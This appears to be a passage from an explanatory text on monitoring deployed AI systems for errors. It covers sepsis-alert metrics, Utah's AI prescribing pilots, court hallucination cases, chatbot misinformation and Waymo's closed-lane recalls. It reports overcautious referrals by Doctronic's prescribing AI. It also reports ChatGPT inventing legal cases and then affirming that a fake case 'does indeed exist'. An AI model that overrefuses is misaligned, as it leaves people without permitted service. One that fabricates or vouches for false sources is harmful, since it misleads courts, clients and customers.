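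The alert burden also depends on how alerts are counted. In the table, each visit or stay counts once, and an alert is correct if sepsis follows at any point before discharge. But a nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When the researchers checked each score separately for sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports the same contrast in another set of patients. The AUC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

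### When an alert changes the outcome

When a system is in use, staff act on its output, and their actions change the outcome that researchers later use to judge the system. The Sepsis-3 definition makes this problem worse because hospitals applying it to their records count a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics.

Suppose 100 patients in a hospital will develop sepsis, and a model raises 300 alerts, 60 of them for those patients. The table shows how the same alerts could appear in the hospital's records.

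| What the staff do | Recorded hits | Recorded misses | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alerts | 60 | 40 | 60% | 20% |
| Treat early and prevent sepsis in 30 flagged patients | 30 | 40 | 43% | 10% |
| Treat 24 other flagged patients, who then meet the definition | 84 | 40 | 68% | 28% |
| Never recognise or treat 10 of the missed patients | 60 | 30 | 67% | 20% |

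The second row shows the best result for patients but the worst statistics for the model. Retraining the model on those records would also teach it that the warning signs in those 30 patients were harmless. In the last row, the worst misses raise the model's measured sensitivity.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have influenced doctors' orders and inflated the model's accuracy, and that their data exclude untreated sepsis. They consider large distortions unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and the sites had already been using alerts from the original model. Still, any orders that alerts prompted would have favoured the new model in the comparison of the two versions, because only its alerts reached staff while the original ran silently.

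Running a model silently before launch avoids the problem, since nobody can act on alerts they don't see. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Drift

A system's error rate can change after launch even if its code stays the same. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the original Epic sepsis model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

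Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the drop in patients would have raised the share to 14%. The rest came from a 43% increase in alerts per day. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the model may have been wrongly flagging COVID-19 as sepsis or correctly identifying more very sick people. Hospitals can't distinguish these possibilities from alert counts alone, but the counts are available every day and can help them decide when to investigate.

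Changes in equipment and record-keeping can have similar effects. A new X-ray machine alters the images a classifier receives. When a laboratory works faster, more patients get a blood count in their first hour, so more of them get a usable score from the new sepsis model. If a hospital starts recording sepsis codes more often, a model judged against those codes will appear to miss more cases even though the patients are the same.

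Audits of unflagged cases detect such changes slowly. In the example at the start of this section, 0.3% of the unflagged cases were real. If that share doubled to 0.6%, staff would need to check about 7,800 unflagged cases from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At 100 checks a month, both samples together would take 13 years. A practical scheme therefore combines daily counts of alerts and unusual inputs, which take little effort to collect but are ambiguous, with a periodic audit that establishes the true outcomes.

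### What a trial can separate

If deaths from sepsis fall after a hospital installs a model, the cause could be the model, a new treatment protocol or a mild winter. A randomised trial, like the Swedish breast-screening trial, can separate the model's effect from the others. A hospital could show the alerts for a random half of its patients, hide them for the rest, and compare deaths in the two groups. It could also measure the model's accuracy more reliably on the patients whose alerts were hidden, because the alerts would not have changed their treatment.

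None of the Epic evaluations can show whether the sepsis model saves lives. The four-site study was not designed to measure deaths, and Wong, Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes. A model with a higher AUC could still fail to save lives if doctors already recognise the patients it flags or are too busy to respond.

Observational studies cover whole hospitals, including patients whom a trial might exclude, and they continue after a trial has ended and the staff have grown used to the alerts. A trial at a single hospital would not have shown that the right threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, and results from a trial that finished in 2019 could not have predicted what happened to the alerts in 2020.

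### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing an AI prescribing system in which physicians check every prescription at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. In a pilot that runs until 5 October 2027, the state allows Nolla Health's app to diagnose mild to moderate acne in adults from photographs and structured questions, and to prescribe creams and other topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews the issued prescriptions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

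The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes requirements that are stricter in some respects. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. A company can apply to move on only after the physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time, with no missed "hard stops", across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are conditions that require the app to block a request or refer it to a person, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. After the first stage, reviews take place weekly, and later monthly on at least 10% of prescriptions.

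If a referral counts as a flag, a missed case is a patient who receives a prescription but should have been referred. The physicians check these cases in the first stage, although most organisations ignore them.

A system with a substantial error rate can still complete a run of cases without an error. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect record rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The last column shows how often a system that harms one patient in 1,000 would pass without an error.

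| Cases without an error | Highest compatible error rate | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 error never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The first two stages can therefore expose a common fault but will probably miss a rare one. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every error. The risk of missing a rare fault is reasonable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but the same schedule would be far too short for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

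The requirement for 95% agreement is also imprecise, because if physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use. Agreement does not guarantee correctness, since a physician looking at the same photograph could overlook the same problem.

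In the final stage, only a 10% sample of prescriptions is read. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong, the sample would have a 59% chance of missing all five. Utah also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The app must then stop prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

An earlier Utah pilot uses Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, when physicians reviewed every case. The AI approved 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the approvals and 69% of the referrals, and thought the remaining referrals were overcautious.

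These figures imply that the AI would catch roughly 75% of the cases that needed a person. Of every 1,000 requests, it would correctly refer about 193 and approve about 65 that the reviewer wanted more information on. When a second physician read the disputed approvals, the share of all approvals that at least one physician considered appropriate rose from 91% to 97%, which would raise sensitivity to about 90%. But the second physician read only approvals that the first had questioned, so this step could reduce the AI's error count but not find errors the first physician had missed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

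The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said it could tune the system to approve more requests. Changing the threshold this way would reduce unnecessary referrals but could also let through more cases that need a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. It also reports a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may change a tool significantly after its approval without the same scrutiny. Evidence from the first stage would then describe an earlier version of the tool.

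Utah has since tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. The whole pilot could originally advance once patients had filled 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, a perfect record would have ruled out only error rates above about 11% in each group. With 250 prescriptions per group, a perfect record rules out error rates above 1.2%.

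### Official monitoring requirements

Such a product may still need federal permission after a state approves it. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should review before release. Utah's AI office says its agreements change only state rules and do not interfere with the FDA's authority.

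The FDA is still working out how to monitor AI devices after release. In September 2025 it requested public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure their performance in real-world use. It asked which measures and data sources to use, what should trigger a closer assessment, and how clinicians' use of a device affects the results. The request imposed no new duties on manufacturers.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027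 and August 2028.

Article 72 does not prescribe an audit of unflagged cases or a minimum sample. A provider could collect extensive data on alerts, complaints and running time without learning the system's sensitivity. Providers also depend on their customers for the evidence, because the hospital holds the records that show which unflagged patients later fell ill.

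## Case reports and incident registers

Some errors become public because a court, a regulator or a journalist investigates a single failure and publishes the details. A single case can show that a failure is possible, and a thorough investigation also shows how the error got past the people who could have stopped it and who was harmed. Collections of cases, such as court databases and lists of recalls, can reveal patterns but not error rates, because they leave out correct outputs and errors that nobody noticed.

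### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

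According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it replied without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT invented them. Each of these requests assumed that such cases existed, like the false-premise questions in AbstentionBench.

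Several people then had a chance to catch the error. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief, read it for style but did not look up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. At some point Schwartz searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. He had found two of the other cases ChatGPT gave him, which may have made the rest more believable.

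When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the reply that the case "does indeed exist". This did not verify the case, because the answer came from the same system as the error. Reading the excerpt would have been a better check, since it starts with a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

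Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly, so the penalty was largely for what they did after the warning. In a separate ruling that day, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late. Avianca's lawyers did not ask to be reimbursed for the time they spent exposing the inventions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a party to the case.

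### The database of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of similar decisions from around the world. He generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. Mata is the best-known early case, but Brazil's electoral court had already fined a lawyer in April 2023 over a submission co-written with ChatGPT.

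The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded an early total in a post also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, and Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor, recorded the latest one.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The database grew by fewer than four cases a day in the first of these periods and by about five a day in the second. The United States accounted for 1,492 cases (68%) of the October total. An analysis of cases up to December 2025, reported by Social Science Space, found that invented citations were the most common type, followed by others such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. In most cases the AI tool was not identified.

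Courts have also found invented evidence in filings. New Mexico's highest court said that ChatGPT had made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone has to compare the filing with the trial record to expose invented testimony, whereas an opponent can look up a citation in a public database.

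Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison in October 2025, found that people without lawyers accounted for most of the US cases. They may use chatbots for more of their filings than lawyers do, and the database does not record how many filings either group made, so the finding does not show that they are more careless than lawyers.

The growth in the total is equally hard to interpret. If courts identified 100 cases among 10,000 filings written with chatbots in one year and 200 among 40,000 the next, the count would double even though the rate had halved. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, which would raise the count even if the number of inventions stayed the same. Paying for a specialist product does not eliminate invented material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve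 documents before answering still invented material at rates of 17% to 33%.

The total also depends on what counts as a case. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The number of inventions within a case also depends on how they are counted. Castel's order names six non-existent decisions submitted by the lawyers, while Charlotin's entry for Mata lists ten. The difference matches the four non-existent cases cited inside *Varghese*.

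Comparing two registers can sometimes give an estimate of how many cases both have missed. If one lists 100 cases, another lists 80 and 60 appear in both, the second has found 60% of the first's cases. If it has also found 60% of all cases, the total is 80/0.6, or about 133. The registers list 120 different cases between them, so both have missed about 13. The method works only if the registers find cases independently. Court databases don't meet this condition, because a citation that no judge or opponent looked up will be missing from all of them.

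### Deloitte's refunded report

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a report on the compliance system for jobseekers' benefits, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The department published it. Chris Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

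Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report in October 2025 and disclosed in it that the team had used a language model, GPT-4o. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte and the department both missed the invented references in their reviews. Rudge caught them because he knew the field well enough to find one title implausible. Taxpayers recovered part of the fee. The false references also credited academics with work they had not written.

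### Two chatbots that spoke for an institution

Lawyers and consultants are supposed to check their sources, but customers have much less reason to check what a company's chatbot tells them about the company's own rules.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page on the same website stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt kept a screenshot, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount and was refused.

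In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not establish what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is better evidence about who is responsible for a chatbot's errors than about how language models fail.

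New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. The news organisation The Markup tested it in March 2024 and found that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and shops that they could refuse cash. Both are illegal in the city. When ten of The Markup's staff separately asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, the chatbot gave all ten the same wrong answer. Detectors that look for inconsistent answers, such as semantic entropy, would have missed this error.

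The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. The warnings left business owners to check the answers themselves, though they had come to the chatbot because they didn't know the rules. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and announced that he would end it to save money.

Moffatt's loss is documented, but there is no evidence of how many other customers got the same answer. The Markup showed that the New York chatbot repeatedly gave illegal advice, but it did not trace a worker who lost tips or a tenant who lost a flat as a result. Anyone harmed this way would probably have blamed the employer or landlord and never have heard of the chatbot.

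### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Its freeway service covered ordinary driving, but when road crews close lanes at short notice, a car must recognise from signs and cones that it may not continue. This table lists the failures through 2026. The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator. The later ones come mainly from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

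| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has added safeguards. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on all its driverless cars. Freeway rides begin to resume on 25 June. |
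| 1 October–6 November | At least eight more cars enter closed lanes. Waymo updates the software again on 6 November. |
| A few days later | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from the state's freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls. |

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the last incursion, on US Route 101, to 5 November, which would put it before the second update. But the recall notice quoted by Wilkins describes three cars entering closed lanes after that update, and KQED's account also fits a later date. On either date, the first update had not been enough to stop the incursions. If the later date is right, the second update failed within days.

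Waymo's report on the spring incidents gives two possible causes. The software either failed to recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car might have detected the cones and driven between them anyway. The June remedy included making the cars slow down when the software detected that they *may* be in a work zone. This is a version of abstention, in which the car takes a safer action because detection is uncertain.

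NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier Waymo recall over a fault that better flood detection would not have fixed. On faster roads, the cars could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the freeway ban because Waymo cars had repeatedly driven into places where people were working. It also cited an incident in which a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company stopped offering freeway rides in every market, not only California. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

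*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The figure of 4,488 is the number of vehicles with the faulty software, not the number of failures. In the June recall, Waymo estimated that all 3,871 vehicles had the defect, while the filing describes 13 incursions.

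### A serious failure and a good average

Waymo also reports that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, according to a November 2026 Fortune article. It is the company's own analysis, but the freeway incidents don't contradict it.

The two findings measure different things. At least 24 cars entered closed lanes in the incidents listed above, but an incursion that injures nobody doesn't count as an injury crash. A few injuries would hardly have changed the average either. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. If the cars had also injured workers in 20 separate incidents, the total would be 200, still 80% fewer than for human drivers. But almost all the extra risk would have fallen on road crews, who had not chosen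 to ride in the cars.

Identical software also makes errors cluster. Seven cars drove into closed lanes on a single day in May, whereas one person's mistake at a row of cones does not cause other drivers to make it. An average over millions of miles therefore describes the risk of an ordinary trip well, but it is unreliable when conditions change for many cars at once. Judging the freeway problem would require the number of incursions per closure encountered, both for Waymo's cars and for human drivers. Waymo's logs should contain most of the data needed to calculate the rate for its cars, but its recall report does not give it.

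### Why medical registers contain few missed cases

When a driverless car enters a closed lane, the car records it and other people can see it, but a missed diagnosis leaves no such trace. The largest study of recalls of AI medical devices, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), examined 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 recalls.

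That category includes wrong measurements and false alarms as well as missed cases. An ordinary miss does not lead to a recall, which requires a defect, such as a software fault that attaches results to the wrong patient. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 90% of fractures, the software is working as described when it misses one in ten.

The FDA also collects incident reports in a public database. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors may report voluntarily. Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports on devices that use machine learning in *More than algorithms*. In 82%, the main problem was the data going into the device, such as a poor image, so few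 of the reports could have been mainly about cases that the software missed. About 16% of the events harmed a patient.

Several things must happen before a miss reaches the database. Suppose software does not flag a breast tumour, the radiologist agrees, and the patient finds a lump 18 months later. Someone has to reopen the old scan, judge that the tumour was visible on it, notice that the software had not marked it, and file a report. If each step happened half the time, the database would receive about 6% of such misses. Even that is optimistic, because the radiologist agreed with the software and the hospital may record the event as a human error.

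The MASAI researchers could count interval cancers because they followed up every participant. In ordinary practice, probably few of those cancers would have led to a device report.

### How a case gets recorded

Each register has its own threshold for inclusion, and each leaves out a different group of errors.

| Register | What must happen first | Errors left out |
|---|---|---|
| Court database | Someone notices an invention and a court addresses it | Citations that nobody looked up, and errors that the parties corrected quietly |
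| Vehicle recalls | The company or the regulator identifies a safety defect | Failures that the company treats as isolated |
| Device incident reports | A manufacturer or hospital learns of harm or a malfunction and links it to the device | Misses discovered late or blamed on a clinician |
| News investigations | A journalist or outside expert tests the system or doubts a document | Tools that no outsider has examined |

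All four over-represent errors that are easy to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can establish in minutes that a case does not exist, but showing that a real case does not support the argument takes a careful reading. The HalluHard test found that models misdescribe real sources more often than they invent them, yet invented citations are the most common entry in the court database, probably because they are the easiest to prove.

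Like surveys, registers can make a careful organisation look worse than a careless one. An empty record is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one knows who looked for errors and how.
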